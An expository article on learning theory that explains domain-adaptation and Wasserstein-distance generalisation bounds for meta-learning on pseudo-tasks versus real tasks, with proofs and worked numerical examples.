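# Generalisation bounds for models trained on pseudo-tasks and tested on real tasks

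## Pseudo-tasks, real tasks and what a bound would promise

A generalisation bound is an inequality that caps a model's error on data outside its training set. Most such bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. This assumption fails for models that train on artificial learning problems, which a program can generate in any number, and are then used on real ones. To argue that the training carries over, some authors borrow an inequality from domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory that studies training on one distribution and testing on another. In its simplest form, the inequality caps error on the real problems at the error on the artificial ones, plus a penalty for training on finitely many of them, plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions.

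### Tasks and task distributions

Suppose a botanist has one labelled photograph of each of five orchid species, and a folder of unlabelled photographs to sort into those five. This small learning problem is called a task. The five labelled photographs are its support set, and the photographs in the folder are its query set. It is a 5-way 1-shot task. *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning* (Hsu, Levine and Finn, 2018) defines an M-way K-shot task as one with M classes, K labelled examples per class to learn from, and some further query examples per class on which to score the resulting classifier.

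Five photographs are far too few to train a neural network from scratch. Meta-training gets around this by training one model on many tasks. In each task, the model receives the support set and predicts labels for the queries, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make fewer mistakes on them. The class labels are arbitrary numbers that change from task to task, so memorising what "class 3" looks like does not help. The model can instead learn a procedure for turning a support set into a classifier. In some methods, this procedure is a few steps of gradient descent from a well-chosen starting point. In others, the model processes the support set and queries together in a single forward pass.

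A task distribution describes how likely each task is to turn up. The idea goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000), which called it an "environment" of related tasks. Each learning problem is a distribution over labelled examples, and the environment is a distribution over those problems. To draw a task, we pick a problem, such as telling five orchids apart, and then sample labelled photographs for it. A face-recognition environment puts most of its probability on problems about faces.

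### Where pseudo-tasks come from

Meta-training on real tasks needs a lot of labels. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah, 2018) reports that a standard supervised method used 24,025 labels to reach 98.83% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The paper's own method reached 95.43% with 25 labels, all in the final task, by meta-training on pseudo-tasks, which are tasks that nobody has labelled by hand.

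One way to get pseudo-tasks is to group unlabelled data by some rule and treat the groups as classes. Whether meta-training works depends on the rule. Hsu and colleagues first grouped images at random, and meta-training failed because nothing connected a task's support examples to its queries. Clustering the raw pixels also failed. They succeeded when they used an existing unsupervised method to map each image to a short vector, clustered the vectors with k-means, and sampled tasks from the clusters. They repeated the clustering with randomly rescaled dimensions to group the same images in different ways.

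Khodadadeh and colleagues built pseudo-tasks without clusters. They drew five images at random, treated each as its own class, and made the queries by distorting copies of the same images. This relies on the five images really belonging to different classes, which by their calculation happens 99.21% of the time on Omniglot, with its 1,200 training characters, but only 85.23% of the time on Mini-ImageNet, with its 64 training classes. The method relies even more on the distortion. With undistorted copies as queries, 5-way 1-shot accuracy on Omniglot was 52.93%, barely above the 52.50% from training with no pseudo-tasks. Blanking out random pixels and shifting the image raised it to 83.80%.

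Later methods refined the grouping. The review *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) describes PsCo, which improves its pseudo-labels during training. *Advancing Graph Few-Shot Learning via In-Context Learning* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to graphs with VISION, a model that builds its pseudo-classes from random nodes and their nearest neighbours.

The other source of pseudo-tasks is a simulator that generates whole datasets, which is the usual approach for tabular data. *TabICLv2* (2026) is typical. It draws a random graph of which variables influence which, draws random functions for the arrows, passes random numbers through them, and takes some variables as features and one as the label. A filter then removes datasets on which a simple tree-based model cannot beat a constant guess, which were roughly 35% of the classification datasets in the first stage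 of training. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) follows a similar recipe and splits each remaining dataset into a context set and a query set, so that each one becomes a task.

The simulator is called a "prior" because it implicitly defines a Bayesian prior over datasets. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) traces this line of work to prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), transformers trained on simulated datasets to predict on a new one. TabPFN applied the idea to tabular classification, and TabICL scaled it to tables of 500,000 rows. *FTFM* (2026) mixes the two sources in its later training stages, where half the tasks are simulated and half come from real public tables in which the training program hides one column and uses it as the label.

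However a designer builds the generator, it defines a distribution over tasks, which the designer chooses without seeing the tasks users will bring. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) informally expresses the hope that the trained network will do better on real tables that look more like the simulated ones, and a bound would have to quantify that similarity.

### Risk, confidence and complexity

Write $\tau$ for a task, $f$ for a model, and $\ell(f,\tau)$ for the fraction of the queries in $\tau$ that $f$ labels wrongly after receiving the support set. Let $P_{\text{pseudo}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$ be the distributions of pseudo-tasks (the source) and real tasks (the target). The risk of a model is its average error over a distribution:

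$$R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_{\text{pseudo}}}[\ell(f,\tau)],\qquad R_{\text{real}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_{\text{real}}}[\ell(f,\tau)].$$

Nobody can compute either average exactly. What the training run does yield is the empirical risk, the average error over the $n$ pseudo-tasks $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ that the generator produced:

$$\hat R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,\tau_i).$$

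*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020) separates two reasons why training error can mislead: the number of tasks is finite, and so is the number of examples in each task. Scoring the model on queries outside each task's support set leaves only the first reason, because the error on those queries is an unbiased estimate of the model's error on that task.

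That shortage still matters, because the training algorithm picked $f$ for doing well on these particular $n$ tasks. A standard result, which Guan and colleagues use as one step of their argument, allows for this. If the tasks are independent draws, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model $f$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models satisfies

$$R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

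The probability here is over the random draw of training tasks. If we repeated the whole procedure many times with a fresh batch of $n$ pseudo-tasks each time, then with $\delta=0.05$ the inequality would fail for at most one batch in twenty, on average. Requiring more confidence loosens the bound only slightly. For $n=10{,}000$, the last term rises from about 0.012 at $\delta=0.05$ to about 0.019 at $\delta=0.001$.

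Risk is an average over tasks, so these bounds give no 95% assurance about the next task. Baxter points out that performance can be very bad on some tasks even when the average is good, though Markov's inequality limits how common such tasks are. If the average error is 0.10, at most a fifth of tasks can have an error of 0.5 or more.

The remaining term, $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$, is the Rademacher complexity. It measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Attach to each training task a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal chance, and look for the model whose errors line up best with the signs, high on the pluses and low on the minuses:

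$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\ell(f,\tau_i)\right].$$

If the class holds a single model, the errors cannot adapt to the signs and the complexity is zero. If the class has a model to match each possible pattern of complete success and complete failure, the complexity is one half. Twice that is 1, so the inequality caps the error at 1 or more, which is true of any model. Real classes fall in between, and a useful value is hard to get for large neural networks. The complexity and confidence terms together make up the estimation term, the part of a bound that comes from training on finitely many tasks.

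### Why ordinary meta-learning bounds stop short

That inequality concerns only pseudo-tasks. Theorists have been proving results of this type for meta-learning since Baxter, whose main theorem gives numbers of tasks, and of examples per task, that are enough for performance on the training tasks to carry over to new tasks from the same environment. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a meta-generalisation bound as one that holds "for any task distribution". Such a bound does not cover training on pseudo-tasks and testing on real ones, because the distribution, whatever it is, must be the same in training and in use.

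Training on more pseudo-tasks does not help with this. Al-Shedivat and colleagues show that for two popular methods the gap between training error and true risk shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows, but with pseudo-tasks that true risk is $R_{\text{pseudo}}$. Suppose a grouping rule sorts the botanist's photographs by background colour. A model could train on a billion such tasks, make no errors on any of them, and still do no better than guessing on species. The same-distribution theorem would still hold, but only for tasks about backgrounds. Simulators can supply new tasks for little more than the cost of computing, so buying more computing can shrink the estimation term but not the mismatch between pseudo-tasks and real tasks.

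In *Transfer Meta-Learning*, Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020) derived bounds with an added term for the shift between the training and test task distributions. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Their example is a health application that meta-trains on one population of users and then serves another with different health profiles. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar bound for agents that learn by trial and error, with a mismatch term that vanishes when there is no shift. According to the paper, adding training tasks may achieve little unless the number relevant to the target grows in proportion.

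*Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning* (Chao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating a whole task as one labelled example, which makes it simpler to see where such a term comes from. A change of task distribution can then be treated like any other change of data distribution, and the existing theory of domain adaptation can be used, provided its assumptions still make sense for tasks.

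### A bound can be true and say nothing

The bound that Guan and colleagues state for VISION has this form:

*error on real tasks ≤ measured error on pseudo-tasks + estimation term + domain-gap term.*

The domain-gap term is the product of a Wasserstein distance and a Lipschitz constant. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the feature distribution of pseudo-tasks into that of real tasks. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the loss can magnify a difference between two inputs.

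Such an inequality can be true without being useful. Error is a fraction, so an upper bound of 1.3 holds for every model. Theorists call a bound above 1 vacuous. To be useful in practice, a bound must also be below the error of random guessing, which is $1-1/N$ for $N$ equally common classes, or 0.8 for the botanist's five orchids. Suppose a model has a measured pseudo-task error of 0.10 and an estimation term of 0.05. If the domain-gap term is 0.20, the bound is 0.35, so the botanist knows the model does better than guessing. If the domain-gap term is 0.70, the bound is 0.85, which is higher than the error of guessing. The model may still be excellent in the second case, but the bound gives no reason to think so.

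Papers that propose bounds rarely compute their values. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tabulated 25 domain-adaptation bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of the whole bound. They then computed four bounds themselves, two from the literature and two of their own adaptations, on digit images and chest X-rays. They arranged the data to be favourable, so that the relation between image and label was the same in source and target, and every type of target image also appeared in the source. All four bounds were still above 1.

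Some of the bounds dropped to informative values once Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose the reference point from which the bound measures how far training has moved the network. This change affects the estimation part of the bound. One of the four bounds measured the shift with a distance from the same broad family as the Wasserstein distance, and early in training this distance was the bound's largest component. Further training could not reduce it because it was computed on the raw images.

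## Bounding error on a new distribution: source error, distance and joint error

The bounds for tasks build on earlier domain-adaptation bounds for single labelled examples. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter. Suppose a company has plenty of labelled email from its current users and wants the filter to work for a new user, who gets different email and has labelled none of it. The current users' email is the source and the new user's email is the target. Ben-David and colleagues bound the filter's target error using three quantities: its source error, a distance between the two distributions of email, and the error of the best single filter for both.

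### Source error, divergence and joint error

Let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the distributions of features $x$ in the source and the target. Each label is 0 or 1. The labelling rules $\eta_S(x)$ and $\eta_T(x)$ give the probability that an example with features $x$ has label 1 in the source and in the target. For any two functions $f$ and $f'$ with values between 0 and 1, write

$$R_S(f,f')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}|f(x)-f'(x)|,\qquad R_T(f,f')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_T}|f(x)-f'(x)|.$$

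The source error of a model $f$ is its average gap from the source labelling rule, $R_S(f)=R_S(f,\eta_S)$, and its target error is $R_T(f)=R_T(f,\eta_T)$. If two models $f$ and $f'$ output only 0 or 1, $R_S(f,f')$ is the probability that they disagree on a source example.

Ben-David and colleagues begin with a simple bound:

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+d_1(P_S,P_T)+\min\{R_S(\eta_S,\eta_T),\,R_T(\eta_S,\eta_T)\}.$$

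The last term is the average difference between the labelling rules. The middle term, $d_1$, is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P_S$ and $P_T$ give to the same set. This distance has two problems. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes the worst case over every measurable set, including sets unrelated to the mistakes the models could make.

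Their solution is to look only at sets on which two models in the class $\mathcal{H}$ disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S,P_T)=2\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|R_S(f,f')-R_T(f,f')\right|.$$

This divergence is never larger than $d_1$, and for a class of limited flexibility it can be estimated from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more accurately the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence, so its value depends on the class as well as the data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two datasets that a linear classifier cannot separate but a non-linear one mostly can, so the divergence between them is small for the linear class and large for the non-linear class.

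The divergence compares models with each other, whereas error compares a model with a labelling rule, which may not be in the class at all. To connect the two, Ben-David and colleagues use the model $f^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest sum of source error and target error. That sum is the joint error:

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\left[R_S(f)+R_T(f)\right]=R_S(f^*)+R_T(f^*).$$

Their main bound, before allowing for finite samples, is then

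$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda.$$

The labelling rules can differ, but if no single model does well on both source and target, $\lambda$ is large and low source error gives little assurance. This could happen if the new user wants newsletters that everyone else reports as spam. Calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels, which the user of the bound lacks. In their table of published bounds, Redko and colleagues mark this bound and the later Wasserstein bounds as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

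### The Wasserstein distance and its dual

To define the Wasserstein distance exactly, picture $P$ as piles of ore at mines and $Q$ as the demand at factories. A transport plan, or coupling, is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $P$ and $x'$ has distribution $Q$. It specifies how much ore goes from each mine to each factory. If $\rho(x,x')$ is the distance between two points, then

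$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\left[\rho(x,x')\right],$$

where the infimum runs over all transport plans.

This definition does not mention models or errors. The connection comes from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which gives a second formula for the same number:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{g\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]\right).$$

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. By the formula, $W_1$ is the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average under one distribution and its average under the other.

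Half of the theorem takes one line to prove. For any plan $\pi$ and any 1-Lipschitz function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(x)-g(x')]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho(x,x')].$$

Choosing the cheapest plan gives $W_1$ on the right. If $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the same argument gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]\right|\le L\,W_1(P,Q).\tag{1}$$

The error bounds use only inequality (1). The other half of the theorem shows that no number smaller than $W_1$ would work for every such $g$. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) sketches a proof. It starts from a more general duality theorem with two functions satisfying $g_1(x)+g_2(x')\le\rho(x,x')$, and replaces them with a single 1-Lipschitz function that does at least as well. The proof assumes that the average distance from a fixed point is finite, so that the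 averages exist.

Take $P$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ uniform on $[0.1,1.1]$. Moving every point 0.1 to the right turns $P$ into $Q$, so $W_1$ is at most 0.1. The function $g(x)=x$ is 1-Lipschitz and has mean 0.5 under $P$ and 0.6 under $Q$, so $W_1$ is also at least 0.1, and therefore exactly 0.1. In practice, people have to estimate $W_1$ from samples, which introduces further error.

### When the distributions do not overlap

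The total variation distance between these two uniform distributions is also 0.1, because the interval $[0,0.1)$ has probability 0.1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$. If we move $Q$ further away, the two distances can differ. With $Q$ on $[1.5,2.5]$, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and $W_1$ is 1.5. With $Q$ on $[10,11]$, the total variation distance is still 1, but $W_1$ is 10.

The difference matters most when two distributions are close but do not overlap. Suppose the source puts equal probability on the 100 points 0.00, 0.01, ..., 0.99, and the target is the same distribution shifted right by 0.005. They share no points, so the total variation distance is 1 and a bound that contains it is vacuous, but $W_1$ is only 0.005. Samples of continuous features behave like this because two samples almost never share a point.

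Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, turn to the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason. Their first bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the source puts probability where the target has none. They also note that total variation is a Wasserstein distance under the metric in which any two different points are 1 apart. Under that metric, moving a point by 0.005 counts as much as moving it by 10.

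The divergence of Ben-David and colleagues is also small for the interleaved points if the class is simple. For example, if every model outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, any two models disagree on an interval. No interval's probability differs between source and target by more than 0.01, so the divergence term $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is 0.01. For a class flexible enough to separate the two sets of points, the term would be 1. $W_1$ does not depend on the class, so a bound that uses it has to restrict the models in some other way.

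### Proving the Wasserstein bound

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, restrict them by smoothness. They assume that every model in $\mathcal{H}$ is $K$-Lipschitz, with outputs between 0 and 1, and prove that

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+2K\,W_1(P_S,P_T)+\lambda.$$

The first step is to show that the gap between two models is smooth. Let $f$ and $f'$ be any two models in the class. By the triangle inequality, for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

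$$|f(x)-f'(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x')|+|f(x')-f'(x')|+|f'(x')-f'(x)|.$$

The first and last terms on the right are each at most $K\rho(x,x')$, so moving from $x'$ to $x$ raises $|f-f'|$ by at most $2K\rho(x,x')$. Swapping the two points shows that it can fall by at most the same amount, so $|f-f'|$ is $2K$-Lipschitz. The factor of 2 allows for the two models' outputs changing in opposite directions.

Next, put $g=|f-f'|$ into inequality (1). Its average is $R_S(f,f')$ under the source and $R_T(f,f')$ under the target, so

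$$R_T(f,f')\le R_S(f,f')+2K\,W_1(P_S,P_T).\tag{2}$$

This covers disagreement between two models. To get from there to error, we go through the best joint model $f^*$:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(f)&\le R_T(f^*)+R_T(f,f^*)\\
&\le R_T(f^*)+R_S(f,f^*)+2K\,W_1(P_S,P_T)\\
&\le R_T(f^*)+R_S(f)+R_S(f^*)+2K\,W_1(P_S,P_T)\\
&=R_S(f)+2K\,W_1(P_S,P_T)+\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the triangle inequality on the target, which bounds the gap between $f$ and the labelling rule by the gap between $f$ and $f^*$ plus the gap between $f^*$ and the labelling rule. The second line is inequality (2), and the third is the triangle inequality on the source. If we replace the $2K\,W_1$ in the second line with $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, the same four lines prove the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

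The proof uses smoothness only in inequality (2), and only for $f$ and $f^*$. The labelling rules appear only in the first and third lines, each of which involves a single distribution, so the rules can jump from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues assume that source and target share one labelling function, but their proof also works with $\eta_T$ in the first line and $\eta_S$ in the third. Any conflict between the two is then included in $\lambda$.

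The smoothness assumption rules out classifiers that jump between 0 and 1, because no finite $K$ allows a jump between neighbouring inputs. The bound applies to a model's graded output, before rounding to a label. If the true labels are certain, a rounded output is wrong only when the graded output is off by at least one half. The error rate after rounding is therefore at most $2R_T(f)$, so a bound of 0.3 on the graded error gives a bound of 0.6 on the error rate.

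An earlier optimal-transport bound comes from Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*. It has the same shape but no factor of $2K$:

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+W_1(P_S,P_T)+\lambda.$$

The distance term $W_1$ has no constant in front of it because the bound's other assumptions already limit how fast the loss can change. The transport cost is the distance between inputs after a kernel has mapped them into a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions in which an inner product gives each function's value at a point. The bound assumes that the loss is convex, symmetric and bounded and obeys the triangle inequality, and that the models lie in a unit ball of such a space. The proof then takes the loss, as a function of the input, to have norm at most 1 in the space that defines the cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss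 at two inputs differs by no more than the transport cost between them, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz with respect to that cost. If its norm could be as large as $M$, the distance term would become $M\,W_1$.

Both theories are still in use. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents both the divergence bound and the kernel version of the Wasserstein bound, each with its $\lambda$.

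A different proof can give a different term in place of $\lambda$. The survey by Redko and colleagues describes a 2009 bound by Mansour and colleagues that uses two models, the best one for the source and the best one for the target. Its leftover term is the target error of the best target model plus the disagreement between the two models on the source. When one model is best for both, this bound is at least as tight as the one with $\lambda$. In general, neither bound is always smaller, and both leftover terms depend on target labels.

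### Applying the duality to the loss itself

There is a shorter proof that avoids $\lambda$. Treat the features and the label as one data point, $z=(x,y)$, and suppose that the loss $\ell(f,z)$ is $L$-Lipschitz in $z$. Inequality (1), with the loss as $g$, immediately gives

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+L\,W_1(P_S^{xy},P_T^{xy}),\tag{3}$$

where $P_S^{xy}$ and $P_T^{xy}$ are the distributions of features and labels together, and the errors are now average losses. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make this assumption about the loss, and so do Wu and colleagues in their Wasserstein bound.

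In general, inequality (3) is the best bound possible if all we know about the target is its distance from the source. Li and colleagues show this with a model that has one parameter $w$, between 0 and 1, and loss $|1-wz|$. In the source, $z$ is always 1, so training gives $w=1$ and zero loss. On any target, the average loss is then the average distance of $z$ from 1. This equals $W_1$, because every transport plan starts with all the probability at 1. With $L=1$, the bound therefore holds with equality for every target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives more general conditions under which the bound cannot be improved. For example, if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from some point, the worst target within distance $r$ of the source raises the error by exactly $rL$.

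Inequality (3) has no $\lambda$ because the distance now includes the labels. If the target had the same features as the source but every label reversed, the distance between features would be zero, but the distance between labelled examples would be large. Calculating that distance requires labelled target examples, however, and anyone with enough of them can measure the target error directly.

To use a distance between features alone, one has to assume that the labelling rule is the same in source and target. Then the expected loss at each input,

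$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f,(x,y))\mid x],$$

is also the same function in both. If $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, inequality (1) gives $R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+L\,W_1(P_S,P_T)$. *FLOW* (2026), a paper on measuring physiological signals remotely, proves a lemma of this kind, with an extra correction for its own method of aligning features. The lemma is for "any distributions P, Q", but its proof uses a single function $g$ for both of them. That step is valid only if the expected loss given the features is the same under $P$ and $Q$. If it is not, the bound needs another term for the difference. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes one, adding a cost for label discrepancy when the true labelling function changes between one distribution and the next.

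The Lipschitz condition on $g$ is also a condition on the labels. Return to the error $|f(x)-\eta(x)|$, with one labelling rule $\eta$ for source and target. If $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz and $\eta$ is $K_\eta$-Lipschitz, then the argument that made $|f-f'|$ smooth shows that the error is $(K+K_\eta)$-Lipschitz, and so

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+(K+K_\eta)\,W_1(P_S,P_T).$$

A labelling rule that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite $K_\eta$, so this bound generally fails for it. The bound of Shen and colleagues still holds, because it uses the smooth model $f^*$ in place of the labelling rule and $\lambda$ accounts for the mismatch. If source and target share a labelling rule that is in the model class, then $\lambda=0$ and $K_\eta\le K$, and both arguments add at most $2K\,W_1$ to the source error. The choice between them matters when the labelling rule is outside the class or changes between source and target.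 Guan and colleagues' bound for VISION has a distance between features and no $\lambda$, so it depends on the assumptions of the second argument.

### The bounds in numbers

Take the source uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target uniform on $[0.1,1.1]$ again. In both, let the label be 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it.

Among threshold models, the one with its threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes on either distribution, so its source error and $\lambda$ are both 0. The source and target probabilities of any interval differ by at most 0.1, so the divergence bound on the model's target error is 0.1, while the true target error is 0.

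The Wasserstein bound needs smooth models, so we take $K=2$. The best 2-Lipschitz model is a ramp that rises from 0 at $x=0.25$ to 1 at $x=0.75$. The gap between the ramp and the labels forms a triangle of width 0.5 and height 0.5, so its area is 0.125. The triangle lies inside both intervals, so source error and target error are both 0.125. No other model in the class has a lower sum of the two errors, so $\lambda=0.25$. The distance term is $2\times2\times0.1=0.4$, and the bound is $0.125+0.4+0.25=0.775$.

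For inequality (3), let the distance between two labelled examples be twice the distance between their features, plus 1 if their labels differ. The loss of any 2-Lipschitz model differs between two examples by no more than this distance, so $L=1$. Shifting every example right by 0.1 contributes 0.2 to the average distance moved. A tenth of the examples cross 0.5 and change label, which adds 0.1. No other transport plan gives a smaller average, so the distance between the distributions is 0.3 and the bound is 0.425.

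| Bound | Source error | Distance term | $\lambda$ | Bound on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues, threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shen and colleagues, ramp with slope 2 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.125 |
| Duality on the loss, features and labels, same ramp | 0.125 | 0.3 | none | 0.425 | 0.125 |

The features-only bound applies to this ramp only because the ramp passes through one half exactly where the label changes. Its error therefore has no jump there and is 2-Lipschitz, so the bound is $0.125+2\times0.1=0.325$. If we slide the ramp right by 0.05, its error jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at $x=0.5$. The error is then not $L$-Lipschitz for any finite $L$, and the features-only bound no longer applies.

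This shift does not increase the ramp's error, but the bound of 0.775 is uninformative, because a model that always outputs one half has an error of 0.5. No choice of $K$ makes the bound useful. A steeper ramp fits the labels better, which lowers the source error, $1/(4K)$, and $\lambda$, which is $1/(2K)$, but it raises the distance term, $0.2K$, which reaches 2 at $K=10$. The sum of the three is smallest when $K$ is about 1.9, where it is still 0.77.

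## From distributions of examples to distributions of tasks

The bounds so far compare distributions of single examples. A meta-trained model handles a whole task at a time, and its error on a query depends on the support set as well as on the query. Inequality (1) still applies, because its proof needs only points with a distance between them, and those points can be tasks. Suppose that $D(\tau,\tau')$ measures how far apart two tasks are, and that the model's error $\ell(f,\tau)$ is $L$-Lipschitz with respect to $D$. Then

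$$R_{\text{real}}(f)\le R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)+L\,W_1^{D}(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}}),\tag{4}$$

where $W_1^{D}$ is the Wasserstein distance with $D$ as the cost of turning one task into another. There is no $\lambda$, for the same reason as in inequality (3): a task includes its labels, so the distance does too. What remains is to choose $D$.

### Measuring how far apart two tasks are

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, identify each task with the distribution of its labelled examples. If $p$ is the distribution behind a pseudo-task and $q$ the one behind a real task, the distance between the two tasks is $W_1(p,q)$. The distance between the task distributions is then a Wasserstein distance built on top of another one, which they call the lifted Wasserstein distance:

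$$\mathbb{W}_1(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}})=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(p,q)\sim\pi}\left[W_1(p,q)\right].$$

The outer plan $\pi$ pairs pseudo-tasks with real tasks. Within each pair, an inner plan moves the examples of one task onto those of the other.

Liu and colleagues' models learn in context, taking labelled examples as input and predicting without changing their weights. The prediction on query $x$ is $f(p,x)$ when the labelled examples come from task $p$. Liu and colleagues assume that this prediction changes by at most $L_f\,(W_1(p,q)+\|x-x'\|)$ when the task changes from $p$ to $q$ and the query from $x$ to $x'$. They prove that a transformer without positional encodings satisfies this for some finite $L_f$ if its weights are fixed and its inputs are bounded. They also assume that the loss is $L_\ell$-Lipschitz in the true label and in the prediction.

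To see how the average loss on a task changes, replace $p$ with $q$ in two steps. Changing only the support examples moves each prediction by at most $L_f\,W_1(p,q)$, so the loss moves by at most $L_\ell L_f\,W_1(p,q)$. Next, change the queries. The losses on two labelled queries differ by at most

$$L_\ell\left(\|y-y'\|+L_f\|x-x'\|\right)\le\sqrt2\,L_\ell\max\{1,L_f\}\,\|(x,y)-(x',y')\|,$$

and inequality (1) turns this into a bound on the average. Adding the two steps shows that the loss on a task is $C$-Lipschitz, with $C=L_\ell\,(L_f+\sqrt2\max\{1,L_f\})$. Inequality (4) then gives

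$$\left|R_{\text{real}}(f)-R_{\text{pseudo}}(f)\right|\le C\,\mathbb{W}_1(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}}).$$

A change of task affects the bound in two ways, because it alters both what the model learns from and what it has to predict. Even with $L_\ell=L_f=1$, $C$ is about 2.41. The result is also idealised, because $f(p,x)$ depends on the whole distribution $p$, while a real support set is only a small sample from it.

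### Three distances that look the same on paper

An expression such as $W_1(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}})$ can stand for at least three quantities:

- **Pooled features.** Mix the examples from all tasks together, drop the labels, and compare the two resulting distributions of features.
- **Unlabelled feature sets.** Keep each task's examples together but drop the labels, and compare the two distributions of feature distributions.
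- **Labelled tasks.** Keep both the grouping and the labels, as Liu and colleagues do.

The pooled distance is never larger than the distance between unlabelled sets, because any plan that moves whole tasks also moves their pooled examples by the same average distance. The distance between unlabelled sets is never larger than the distance between labelled tasks, because two labelled examples are at least as far apart as their features. Inequality (4) requires the distance between labelled tasks, the largest of the three, because the error depends on the labels. Replacing it with a smaller one can make the inequality false.

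Suppose each point has one feature, with value 0 or 1. In half of the real tasks every point is at 0, and in the other half every point is at 1. Each pseudo-task has half its points at 0 and half at 1. The pooled distributions are identical, so the pooled distance is 0. But turning a pseudo-task into a real task of either kind means moving half of its points by 1, so the distance between the within-task distributions is 1/2. A model can use this feature to sort queries in every pseudo-task, but not in any real task, because all the points in a real task have the same value.

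Labels can differ even when the feature sets match. Suppose the background and species in each of the botanist's photographs are both coded 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common in every task. The label is the background in pseudo-tasks and the species in real tasks. Both unlabelled distances are 0. If the distance between labelled examples is the distance between their features, plus 1 if their labels differ, then the distance between labelled tasks is 1/2, because half of the photographs are labelled differently in the two kinds of task.

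| How pseudo-tasks differ from real tasks | Pooled features | Unlabelled sets | Labelled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature value shifted by 0.1, labels unchanged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Points mixed in each pseudo-task, all alike in each real task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| Labelled by background instead of species | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

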